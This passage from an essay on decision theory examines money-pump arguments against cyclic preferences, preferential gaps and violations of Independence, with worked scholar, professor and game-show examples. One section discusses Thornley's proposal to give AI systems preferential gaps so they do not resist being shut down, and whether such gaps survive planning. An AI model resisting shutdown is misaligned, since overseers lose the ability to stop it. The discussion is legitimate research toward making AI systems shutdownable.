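To see what difference the extra option makes, suppose a lawyer in the corridor offers to draw up an agreement that would make it impossible for the scholar to give up the full professorship. If the scholar refuses to pay the dean and doesn't sign the agreement, they expect to end with B, as before. What they do at node 1 depends on the lawyer's fee:

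| Lawyer's fee | If the scholar pays the dean | If the scholar signs the agreement | The scholar's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, less $20 | A | Sign |
| $5 | A, less $20 | A, less $5 | Sign |
| $30 | A, less $20 | A, less $30 | Pay the dean |

If the agreement is free, the scholar keeps the full professorship and all their money without giving up any of their preferences. If the lawyer charges $5, the scholar avoids paying the dean but still pays for a job they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The lawyer then profits in the same way as McClennen's entrepreneur. At $30, the agreement is useless because it costs more than the $20 the dean would take, so the dean gets his money.

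Gustafsson objects to both the Revision and the Constraint accounts. If changing one's preferences or binding oneself is an extra option, we can imagine a situation in which its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The money-pump argument needs only one such situation, so pointing out that agents in other situations could cheaply hire lawyers to bind themselves doesn't answer it.

If a free device could enforce any policy, the scholar could have A, B or C without paying, but would again need something like the Uncovered-Choice Rule to decide which policy to enforce.

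Rabinowicz denies that being resolute has to be an extra option, as it would be if the scholar made a single decision and the rest followed automatically. As he puts it, "a resolute agent is not a robot." At each node, a resolute person could deviate but decides not to, so they make a series of choices in the original tree. This describes resolute people better than the Constraint account does, but it doesn't explain why the scholar should decide to keep A at node 3, so it has to be combined with one of the other accounts.

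Suppose someone builds an agent that has the scholar's preferences but can't depart from its policy. The dean can't get $20 from this agent if its policy is to refuse everything, and the agent doesn't have to pay a lawyer. But it has no choices at nodes 2 and 3, so it isn't really facing the upfront pump. Gustafsson, who thinks there is no rational luck, can also say that the agent's preferences are no more rational than those of an ordinary scholar who loses $20.

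A designer who only wants the agent to keep its money may not care about that. Bratman suggested in 1992 that people and machines might need different standards for sticking to plans. He preferred a restricted approach for reflective people, but conjectured that "two-tier consequentialism" might better suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources. In a two-tier theory, one chooses general habits by their results and judges particular actions by whether they come from good habits. This suits a designer, who can compare whole policies before the agent faces any offers. The scholar at node 3 can no longer make the same comparison, because most of the policies are no longer available.

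### Caring about keeping to the plan

According to the Second-Order account, the scholar prefers C but also wants to be steadfast. If that wish is strong enough, they refuse C.

Gustafsson replies that if the scholar cares about steadfastness, that concern should already count in their overall preferences. If it matters enough to decide the choice, then all things considered they prefer keeping A to abandoning the plan for C, and we don't need a second level of preference to explain the refusal. If the wish to be steadfast instead stayed outside the scholar's overall preferences and overrode them, the scholar would be refusing what they prefer all things considered, which is the Counter-Preferential account again.

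The Fine-Grained account describes outcomes partly by whether the agent kept to the plan. Considering only the jobs, the scholar prefers C to A, but they prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it." They can therefore refuse C without acting against any preference.

An example from the economist Mark Machina seems to support this way of including the past. A mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up heads, so Abigail wins. The mother could still give the treat to Benjamin or toss again, but she now prefers to give it to Abigail. This preference seems rational even though it depends on a coin toss that is already over.

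Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but thinks this is because she cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. The mother tossed the coin because she cares about fairness, and that is still a reason to respect the result. The scholar, however, adopted their policy to avoid paying the dean. Once they have reached node 3 without paying, that purpose gives them no reason to refuse C, and Gustafsson thinks that merely having adopted a plan isn't a reason to follow it.

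The scholar might instead care about not being pumped. In the standard pump, they could then refuse the last trade, because swapping B for A− would mean paying for something they once had for free. Gustafsson objects that losing contract A is now a sunk cost, a loss they can't reverse. Similarly, someone with an expensive ticket to a dull concert has lost the money whether or not they stay, so the price is no reason to stay.

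In the upfront pump, a preference against being pumped works in a different way:

1. At node 3, the scholar can no longer be pumped, because they have already refused to pay. They care only about the jobs, so they would take C.
2. At node 2, they can't be pumped either. They would take B, because they prefer it to C.
3. At node 1, they therefore have to choose between "A−, having been pumped" and "B, without being pumped." They prefer the second, so they refuse to pay and end with B.

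The dean gets nothing, but the scholar still loses the full professorship. Gustafsson thinks even this refusal is irrational. The scholar knows at node 1 that they won't keep A for free, so they should already treat the loss of A as sunk when they compare A− with B.

If the scholar should ignore the loss of A, paying for A− may seem unproblematic, which would undermine the complaint against money pumps. Gustafsson answers that paying for something is irrational when one can still keep it for free, but not necessarily once that is no longer possible. In the upfront pump, he again blames the scholar's preferences, not the payment.

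Not everyone accepts Gustafsson's restrictions on what people may care about. Robert Nozick, for instance, denied that people should always ignore sunk costs. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory, which would allow any consistent preferences. But John Broome also defended such limits, arguing that without them the requirements of rationality would place no real constraint on people.

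A general wish to be reliable is harder to dismiss than an attachment to one particular plan. Someone might value being a person who does what they decided to do, and they would still value it after the dean stopped making offers. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. A scholar with that desire may have a lasting reason to refuse C. But if Thoma is right, the same desire also gives them a reason to follow orthodox decision theory, which doesn't allow cyclic preferences.

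### Is a series of choices an option?

The five accounts of resoluteness all try to explain how the scholar could rationally refuse three offers in a row. Another response, which Hedden (2013) defends in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, is that refusing all three was never one of the scholar's options at node 1, so failing to refuse them all was not irrational.

Hedden calls a series of actions tragic if, at every point, the person would have preferred some other possible series. In one of his examples, borrowed from Derek Parfit, a left-wing Russian nobleman aged 20 will inherit $100,000 at 60, and he knows he will be right-wing by then. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to make the donation available to him. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would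 rather keep the $100,000 than make both.

According to Hedden, a person's options at a given time are only the decisions they can make at that time. At 20, the nobleman can decide to donate now and not later, but he can't yet carry out the second part. If he doubts that his older self will respect the decision, it may be rational to donate now, and at 60 it may then be rational to make the other donation. The result is bad, but neither decision has to be irrational. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves, in which each does what it judges best and both end up worse off.

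Part of his argument is that rationality should give people guidance they can use. Suppose a hiker could safely cross a swollen creek but seriously doubts it. It would be odd to call the hiker irrational for looking for another crossing. Similarly, if the scholar doubts that they would refuse C, it isn't much use to tell them at node 1 that they ought to refuse all three offers.

Rabinowicz makes a related point with a married couple who share their possessions but decide separately. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter can get the wife to swap X for Y, the husband to swap Y for Z, and the wife to swap Z for X, charging them along the way. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and neither has to be irrational. The couple would do better if they coordinated their decisions, but Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires either of them to bring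 this about. He says the same about coordination between one person's earlier and later selves.

*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) argues that an agent who reasons competently can be exploited only if it decides questions one by one. Deciding everything together can be demanding and inconvenient, so money pumps give anyone who wants to decide questions separately a practical reason to have orderly preferences. But they don't show that disorderly preferences are irrational in themselves.

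Isaac Levi went further and rejected all arguments based on choices at different times, accepting only those about choices made at a single time. Part of his case against a related argument about bets was that the agent could avoid the later bets by refusing the earlier ones. Rabinowicz notes Brian Skyrms's point that this fails if the bookmaker will come back whatever the agent does. Hedden's argument doesn't have this weakness, because it allows that the agent may be unable to avoid the loss.

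Gustafsson can give Hedden the same reply he gives anyone who says the scholar isn't to blame for paying, which is that he is criticizing the scholar's preferences, not the scholar's decisions. He therefore doesn't need to claim that paying at node 1 was a mistake, or that the scholar could have settled all three answers there.

Hedden thinks this still leaves a gap, because an attitude can have bad results without being irrational. He gives the example of people with an inflated opinion of their talents, who tend to be happier and more successful, though this doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational. Likewise, a set of preferences can cost someone money and still be rational.

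The nobleman loses because his politics change, and the married couple lose because they disagree, but the scholar wants the same things throughout and still ends up with less money and nothing in return. That makes it more reasonable to blame the scholar's preferences than either spouse's, but it doesn't prove that the scholar's preferences are irrational.

Hedden suggests that cyclic preferences may still be irrational, for a reason unrelated to trading. If preferences should follow the balance of reasons, the scholar's preferences are rational only if there is more reason to want A than B, more to want B than C, and more to want C than A. Hedden thinks this is impossible, because if the first two are true, there must be more reason to want A than C.

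### Separability and exploitation

Most of this dispute depends on separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to what they should do at a node. If separability holds, the scholar's policy makes no difference to what they should do at node 3, unless it has changed what they want or can do.

To see the appeal of the principle, imagine a second scholar who has the same preferences and also holds contract A, but has never met the dean before. The dean offers both scholars a swap for C, so they have the same two options with the same consequences. It seems strange that one should accept and the other refuse just because one of them made a plan earlier in the day.

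The main argument against separability is that agents who follow it can lose money that resolute agents keep. McClennen and Gauthier think a theory of rational choice should help people achieve their aims, so they count this loss as a reason to reject separability. A defender of separability can answer that the loss is a reason to want to be resolute, or to pay for a binding device if it is cheap enough. It doesn't follow that refusing C is rational once the scholar reaches node 3. On that question, the comparison with the second scholar seems more convincing than the argument from lost money.

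Rabinowicz favors a compromise that he calls wise choice. A wise chooser considers only the plans they would actually carry out if they adopted them. For a scholar with strong self-control, these can include refusing every trade, but for one with weak self-control, they can't. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, explains that wise choice, unlike sophisticated choice, doesn't assume separability over time. It also doesn't require people to be resolute, because he regards self-control as a useful ability that rational people can lack.

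Whether it is rational to follow a policy at every node is a separate question from whether an agent that follows it can be exploited. Even if refusing C is irrational, the dean can't pump a scholar who will refuse every offer, because each trade needs the scholar's signature.

In the upfront pump, the scholar can avoid being exploited even if they fail to follow the policy. Suppose they wrongly believe that they will refuse every offer. They refuse to pay the $20 and refuse B, but give in at node 3 and take C. They have paid nothing and have a job they prefer to the one they started with. In the standard pump, failing to follow the policy can leave the scholar worse off, as happened to the naive scholar who aimed for B.

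The two questions are harder to keep apart for a scholar thinking about their own future choices. As Gauthier points out, a person who believes they are rational can't sincerely intend to do something they believe would be irrational. If the scholar accepts separability and expects to remain rational, they can't expect to refuse C at node 3, so they can't rely on the policy at node 1, and they pay the dean $20. A scholar who rejects separability, or who has never thought about it, may be able to trust the policy and keep the money.

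## Can an agent that cannot compare some options avoid being pumped?

The scholar in the dean's office can compare any two options, but the scholar's preferences run in a circle. Other people can't compare some options at all. Suppose a law professor who plays the clarinet visits the same dean. The professor holds a contract to teach law (A), and the dean can also offer a place in the university orchestra (B). After a lot of thought, the professor doesn't prefer either job, but wouldn't call them equally good. These preferences don't run in a circle, so the pumps that exploited the scholar won't work on the professor.

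Expected utility theory rules out an agent that cannot compare some options. Its Completeness axiom requires an agent, given any two prospects, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Gustafsson defends this axiom with a separate money pump. His arguments for the theory's other axioms rely on Completeness, so they also depend on whether that pump works.

### How a gap differs from indifference

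An agent can lack a strict preference between A and B in two ways. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent (A ∼ B). If it finds neither at least as good as the other, it has a preferential gap (A ∥ B), which, unlike indifference, violates Completeness.

In both cases the agent might pick either option, but a small payment tells the two cases apart. Someone indifferent between two $10 bills will take whichever one comes with an extra cent. The professor stays undecided even if keeping the law contract would cost $20:

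A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B

Gustafsson points out that without this insensitivity, the distinction between indifference and gaps would make no practical difference. If all of an orderly agent's indifferences turned into gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap survives some souring of at least one option. He also assumes that, for a rational agent, it then survives some souring of the other. If the professor is so perplexed that a $20 loss on the law contract doesn't settle the matter, a small enough loss on the orchestra contract shouldn't settle it either.

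Numbers can't represent these preferences. If two options had equal numbers whenever the agent had no preference between them, A and A− would both have the same number as B, so A couldn't have a higher number than A−.

The professor has compared the two jobs and still ranks neither above the other. Not having compared two options yet isn't enough for a gap, because for Gustafsson, preferring X to Y means being disposed to rank X higher if one compared them. People can therefore have complete preferences without having considered every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

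Philosophers often test for gaps in an agent's preferences by slightly improving one option. Let A+ be the law contract with a $20 bonus, and suppose the professor has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. If their preferences were complete, they would find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+, while preferring A+ to A. We can infer a gap only if we assume that the professor's preferences contain no such loop. *Small amendment arguments* (2025), by van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, derives the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. Van Hees and colleagues add that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the preferences are complete.

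### A pump that permits the loss

Suppose the dean announces two offers. He will first offer to swap the law contract for the orchestra contract for free. If the professor accepts, the dean will then offer to sell back the law contract for $20. Ruth Chang suggested this arrangement in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

| Policy | The professor ends with |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | A |
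| Accept the first, refuse the second | B |
| Accept both | A− |

Refusing the first offer dominates accepting both. But the professor doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A−, so neither trade on its own goes against their preferences.

Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if the agent is rationally required to take every step. This one is non-forcing, because the professor's preferences allow the loss without requiring it. Suppose the professor tosses a fair coin whenever they have no preference. They keep A half the time and finish with B or A− a quarter of the time each. The dean makes $5 a visit on average, but he gives up the orchestra contract in a quarter of the visits, which he may not want to do. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone.

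The professor can avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first offer. A second tree, which Gustafsson traces to Peter Hammond, removes that solution. The professor first picks between two branches, one leading to a choice between A− and B, the other to a choice between A and B−. Each branch lets the professor pay for a job that the other branch offers for free. The professor still doesn't have to pay, and the dean may again end up swapping one job for another.

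### Never settling for less than one turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with preferential gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Thornley had suggested giving AI systems such gaps so that they would willingly shut down when someone pressed a button. Petersen explains in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this plan would be less promising if the gaps made those systems lose things they wanted.

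At the second offer in Chang's pump, the policy rules out A− because the professor has already turned down A, which is better. The professor keeps the orchestra job and doesn't mind, because they never preferred A− to it.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to go against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can use backward induction. His proof is by contradiction:

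1. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z.
2. Suppose the policy makes it act against a preference. The policy must then forbid one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y. It must also leave only Z, even though the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Z as well.
4. So everything the agent could get by turning down X was worse than X. An agent that knew the offers and looked ahead would have taken X, which contradicts the first step.

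The result extends to larger trees. If strict preferences are transitive and the number of endings is finite, there is at least one ending such that the agent prefers no other ending to it. An agent that picks such an ending at the start and heads for it will never turn down an ending it prefers, either at the start or at any later node.

The proof doesn't help the scholar, whose preferences aren't transitive. Under Thornley's policy, the scholar must keep B at the last node of the standard pump because they turned down A earlier. But they prefer A− to B, so following the policy means going against a preference. The professor needs much less self-control, since the policy only settles choices where they have no preference.

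### The gain a veto misses

The professor could follow an even simpler rule and trade only for something they prefer to what they have. That stops Chang's pump at the first offer. John Wentworth once thought that an agent like this was safe, but in 2023 he and David Lorell argued that it gives up free gains.

Suppose the dean offers B for A, then A+ for B. A professor who trades only for what they prefer refuses the first offer and keeps A. They could have accepted both offers and had the same job with a $20 bonus, so the rule has led them to a dominated policy.

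Wentworth and Lorell's example is a pizza they have to share. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They swap their pizza for another only if both want to. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

This can leave them worse off. Suppose that three times out of four they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. The rest of the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. Before they know which will happen, they could agree that Wentworth will always give up that veto and that Lorell will give up the other one a third of the time.

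| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| With the agreement | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences will tend to make contracts with themselves, or bind themselves in advance, until those preferences are complete.

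Thornley replied that the argument assumes a myopic veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can instead follow what he calls the Caprice Rule. The rule treats an agent with gaps as having several utility functions that rank some options differently, like the two people sharing the pizza. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. It can choose any series that this doesn't rule out.

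A professor who follows this rule and knows about both offers won't stop at A, because accepting both leads to A+. They don't need a contract to do this, and they still have no preference between A and B when the dean offers only those two.

If the professor doesn't know that A+ is coming, they may keep A and miss the bonus. But Thornley says this gives them no reason to change their preferences, because they don't know what they missed. He compares it to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

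Wentworth and Lorell had also considered a far-sighted designer who chooses the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley answers with an example in which completing the preferences doesn't help. With probability ½ the agent can take A at once, or take B and later swap it for A+. Otherwise, it can take B at once, or take A and later swap it for B+. The agent doesn't know about the later swaps, and chooses A with probability *p*. Its chance of ending up with a dominated policy is

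½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

so the designer gains nothing by making it always choose A or always choose B. This depends on the two situations being equally likely. If the first is more likely, the designer can reduce the chance of a loss by making the agent choose B.

### Not knowing which offers will come

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule relies on the agent knowing in advance which trades will be available. Someone can think carefully about the future without knowing whether a stranger will offer pepperoni for an anchovy pizza next week. Wentworth suspected that rules like Thornley's work because the decision trees are small and simple.

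Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose the professor thinks there is a 50% chance that the dean will offer A+ after they accept B, and expects to take it with probability *p*. Accepting B then gives them A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise. They compare this lottery with A. If they prefer one, they choose it, and if they have no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same method works in decision trees of any size, as long as the agent has some idea of how likely each offer is.

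This answers the objection about dominance, but it also supports part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument. In the pizza example, the Caprice Rule forbids the pair from keeping their vetoes, because the agreement is better on both utility functions. So the pair should trade mushroom for anchovy every time, and anchovy for pepperoni some of the time. A single person who preferred anchovy to mushroom and was indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni could make the same trades.

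This holds more generally because of the geometry behind Wald's theorem. If an agent has finitely many policies and utility functions and can choose between policies at random, every undominated policy does best on some weighted average of the utility functions. So once the agent chooses such a policy for a whole tree, it acts as if it had a single utility function throughout that tree. But its preferences don't determine the weights. It could have chosen another undominated policy with different weights, and it may do so in the next tree.

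Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps may not care about keeping them. If the professor came to prefer A to B, they would choose A whenever both were available, and they don't object to that now. Thornley hasn't found a convincing reason for the professor to resist the change.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* is a more formal rule for agents with incomplete preferences. It builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley's Strong Maximality, which applies within a single choice. Under Bradley's rule, the agent eliminates any option that it likes less than another, then any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one.

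Petersen's rule applies this to plans and adds a tie-breaker. At each node, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that another acceptable plan beat at an earlier node. At the second offer in Chang's pump, both B and A− are acceptable to the professor, but A beat A− at the start, so the professor keeps B. Like Thornley's policy, the tie-breaker never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

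The rule doesn't require transitive preferences. Petersen assumes only that the agent never has a series of preferences in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. The scholar's preferences still violate this weaker assumption.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would have allowed it to. Petersen proves the following results for agents that know the tree:

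| Tree | How the agent chooses | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|---|
| No chance events | Myopic, using Strong Maximality | Unexploitable |
| No chance events | Naive or sophisticated, using Petersen's rule | Opportunistic |
| Chance events | Naive, using Petersen's rule | Opportunistic, if the chance of an event never depends on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Chance events | Sophisticated, using Petersen's rule | Opportunistic, even if the chance of an event depends on such plans |

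Sophisticated agents need the tie-breaker. Ordinary backward induction gives no prediction when the agent has no preference at a later node. Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into one version for each choice the agent might make there, then picking the version with the best solution. Petersen shows that an agent doing this with Strong Maximality alone can still pass up a sure gain, but that an agent using the new rule can't.

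### Do the gaps survive?

A rule that protected agents by gradually filling the gaps in their preferences would be no use to Thornley. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and argues that it doesn't arise when the agent knows the decision tree. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers the hay, because it could have picked either when it set off.

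A critic who commented on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thinks this is beside the point. The critic argues that all the trammelling still happens, at the first moment, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. For Thornley's purpose, the critic says, what matters is what an agent actually does, not what else it would have been allowed to do.

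Both descriptions fit the mule, and which matters more depends on why one is interested in the gap in its preferences. If the aim is to study those preferences, it matters that the mule might have gone for the water. But anyone who needs the mule to remain willing to go either way after it sets off has good reason to side with the critic.

Petersen's other results are about agents that don't know the whole tree and haven't considered some of the offers they will get. If the unexpected part of the tree contains no new options, the rule leaves the agent's choices between incomparable options as open as before, but new options are more of a problem.

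Suppose the professor has turned down A+, the law contract with a bonus, for B, the orchestra contract. The dean then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A, the law contract without the bonus. The professor cannot compare A and B, but they have already turned down A+, which is better than A. A version of Petersen's rule that also takes earlier options into account requires them to keep B, so they have to act as if they preferred B to A.

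Petersen proves that this has a limit. If strict preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can still choose freely among mutually incomparable options that no other option beats. In the example, A is excluded because A+ beats it, but the professor was free to choose between A+ and B.

A further proposition gives a minimum number of options that stay open in this way. It assumes that the options fall into classes, with two options comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. At least as many options then stay open as there are classes. This is a strong assumption. The professor might be unable to compare the two jobs at their present salaries, but would surely choose law if it paid a million dollars more. That better-paid law job is comparable with both A and B, so the three jobs can't be sorted into such classes, and the minimum isn't guaranteed. The guarantee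 holds only where no amount of money would make the options comparable.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's pump doesn't force anyone to lose money, so he builds one that he thinks does. The professor starts with the law contract. The dean announces four offers and stops as soon as the professor accepts one.

1. Pay $20 to keep the law contract (A−).
2. Pay $40 to keep the law contract (A−−).
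3. Swap it for the orchestra contract for free (B).
4. Swap it for the orchestra contract and pay $20 (B−).

If the professor refuses all four, they keep the law contract for free. Gustafsson assumes these payments are too small to outweigh the difference between the jobs.

Ordinary backward induction doesn't settle the choice at the fourth offer, because the professor has no preference between A and B−. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution for cases where you can either take X now or go on to a later choice between a souring of X and another option, Y. If you don't prefer Y to the souring, you should take X now, because going on can't get you anything you like more and might get you something worse.

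| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | What the professor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A | Either, because of the gap |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept, since B− is worse than B and A is no better |
| 2 | A−− | B, through offer 3 | Either, because of the gap |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept, since A−− is worse than A− and B is no better |

So the professor pays $20 for the contract they already had. The first step looks absurd in the same way as the upfront pump's. The professor pays because they might otherwise pay $40, even though only their own choice could make them do so.

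This pump isn't BI-terminating, because the professor might refuse the second offer without being irrational. Even so, Gustafsson avoids assuming that the professor stays rational after a mistake. Suppose the professor could reach the fourth offer by rational choices alone. They would still trust themselves to choose rationally there, so precaution would require accepting the third offer, and they couldn't have reached the fourth rationally. Now suppose they could reach the third offer rationally. They would accept it, so precaution would require paying $20 at the first offer, and they couldn't have reached the third rationally either. The remaining possibility is that they could rationally reach the second offer but not the third. They would then accept the second, so refusing to pay $20 at the first would cost them $40. They therefore have to accept the first offer.

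### Is precaution a requirement?

Gustafsson argues for the precaution principle from Chang's pump. Accepting both offers is irrational, because the professor ends up with A− when they could have kept A. If the professor's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the professor can only choose between A− and B and has no preference between them, so it must be the first. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what one does later, so accepting the first offer is irrational even if the professor goes on to keep B.

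The last step has some odd results. Suppose a customer can't decide between two coats at the same price. The gray one is final sale, but the shop will swap the blue one for the gray one for a $5 fee. The customer expects to learn nothing new after buying. According to the precaution principle, they have to buy the gray coat, because if they buy the blue one, they might later pay $5 to swap it for a coat they could have bought without the fee. If the shop stopped allowing exchanges, buying the blue coat would be fine again.

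That advice makes sense for a customer who worries about changing coats on a whim, but much less for one who knows they never exchange anything. Gustafsson considers this objection, imagining an agent who is certain to follow a particular rule for breaking ties. He replies that his argument doesn't refer to what the agent believes about its future choices, so its premises should be just as plausible when the agent is certain.

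The reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because a customer who has good reason to expect to keep the blue coat isn't taking the risk that made precaution seem sensible. If they unexpectedly exchange it, they have wasted $5, but it isn't obvious that they should have foreseen this when they bought it.

Rabinowicz describes a case that supports this doubt. An agent is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. The first ranking supports trading A for B, and the second supports trading B for A−. On either ranking, making both trades is worse than keeping A, but neither trade has to be irrational by itself. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to be myopic to make the first trade on that basis. Rabinowicz then supposes that the agent is nearly certain, but wrong, that it will keep B. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the whole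 series can't help the agent avoid it at any moment.

But Thornley's policy does guide the agent when the dean offers A−. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can decline. Gustafsson can't accept this as a requirement of rationality, because it makes the right choice depend on an option that is no longer available, which conflicts with separability.

### Following a plan unless one prefers to deviate

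The account of resolute choice that Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach can help the professor, although it couldn't help the scholar. On this approach, an agent that adopts a plan follows it as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson finds the idea in Rabinowicz's work from 1995.

Suppose the professor plans to refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump. At the fourth offer, they have no preference between A and B−, so they follow the plan and refuse. They can predict this at the third offer, so refusing there leads to A and no longer risks ending with B−. They have no preference between A and B, so they refuse again. Refusing the second offer also leads to A, which they prefer to A−−, and refusing the first leads to A, which they prefer to A−. The professor keeps the law contract and all their money without going against any of their preferences.

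Gustafsson agrees that a professor who happens to follow their plans doesn't break separability by doing so. But he answers that if nothing requires them to follow their plans, taking B− at the fourth offer wouldn't be irrational, and his argument for precaution still applies. He sees no reason why taking B− would be irrational. The professor planned to keep A instead of taking B− only because B− was worse than B, and by the fourth offer B is no longer available.

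The professor can grant that taking B− would have been rational too, but they still know that they will refuse it and will have nothing to regret if they do. The precaution principle is hard to accept here because it implies that they make a mistake by refusing B at the third offer, even though they know that this will leave them with A, which they like no less than B. In the upfront pump, the scholar could keep A only by turning down a job they preferred, so Gustafsson has a much better reason to say that a rational scholar couldn't count on doing so.

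In *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025), published in *Theory and Decision*, Gustafsson again argues that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps.

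## Can caution about risk or ambiguity be pumped?

The law professor's trouble came from jobs they couldn't compare. Someone who can compare any two prospects, and whose preferences never run in a circle, can still violate another axiom of expected utility theory, Independence. Suppose you prefer prospect A to prospect B, and you are offered two gambles on the same die roll. If the roll goes well, the first gamble gives you A and the second gives you B. If it goes badly, both give you the same result. Independence requires you to prefer the first gamble.

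Gustafsson describes preferences that break this rule. Suppose a game show contestant has them. The contestant would rather have $1 million for sure than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and so try for the larger prize.

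Both comparisons involve the same two prizes. The only difference is whether the contestant must first roll a number from 1 to 4:

| Prize | With no roll | If the contestant must first roll 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for sure | Two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| A coin toss for $3 million | One-in-two chance of $3 million | One-in-three chance of $3 million |

The contestant prefers the $1 million when there is no roll and the coin toss when there is one. No measure of value *u* fits both preferences. If getting nothing has value 0, the first preference requires

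*u*($1M) > ½ *u*($3M)

Multiplying both sides by two-thirds gives

⅔ *u*($1M) > ⅓ *u*($3M)

but the contestant's other preference requires the opposite.

### The Independence Money Pump

Suppose the contestant holds a ticket that pays $3 million if they roll 1 to 4 and then win a coin toss. The host announces two offers:

1. Before the roll, the contestant can pay $1,000 to keep the ticket, and the host will make no more offers.
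2. If the contestant doesn't pay and rolls 1 to 4, the host will offer to swap the ticket for $1 million.

The contestant first considers the last choice. After a roll of 1 to 4, the ticket is a coin toss for $3 million, and they prefer $1 million for sure, so they would swap. Refusing to pay therefore leads to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Paying leads to a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $1,000. They prefer the chance at $3 million, as long as $1,000 is too little to change their mind, so they pay.

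| Policy | Roll 1 to 4, heads | Roll 1 to 4, tails | Roll 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay at once | $2,999,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Refusing both offers dominates paying, because it saves $1,000 whatever happens. As in the upfront pump, paying ends the trading, so the argument doesn't require the contestant to trust themselves after a mistake.

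A contestant who doesn't look ahead escapes this pump, because they refuse to pay and later swap anyway, but they are vulnerable to another. Suppose they start with $1,000 in cash and a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The host offers to exchange both for the $3 million ticket, and they accept. If they roll 1 to 4, he offers $1 million for the ticket, and they accept again. They end up with the prospect they started with, minus the $1,000. Elga and Gustafsson use a similar arrangement against myopic and naive choosers.

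### Allais's choices

The best-known violation of Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves four lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. Gustafsson builds a separate pump for people with these preferences. Suppose the host tosses a coin and gives the contestant lottery 3 on heads or lottery 2 on tails. The host then offers, for $2,000, to replace lottery 3 with lottery 4, or lottery 2 with lottery 1.

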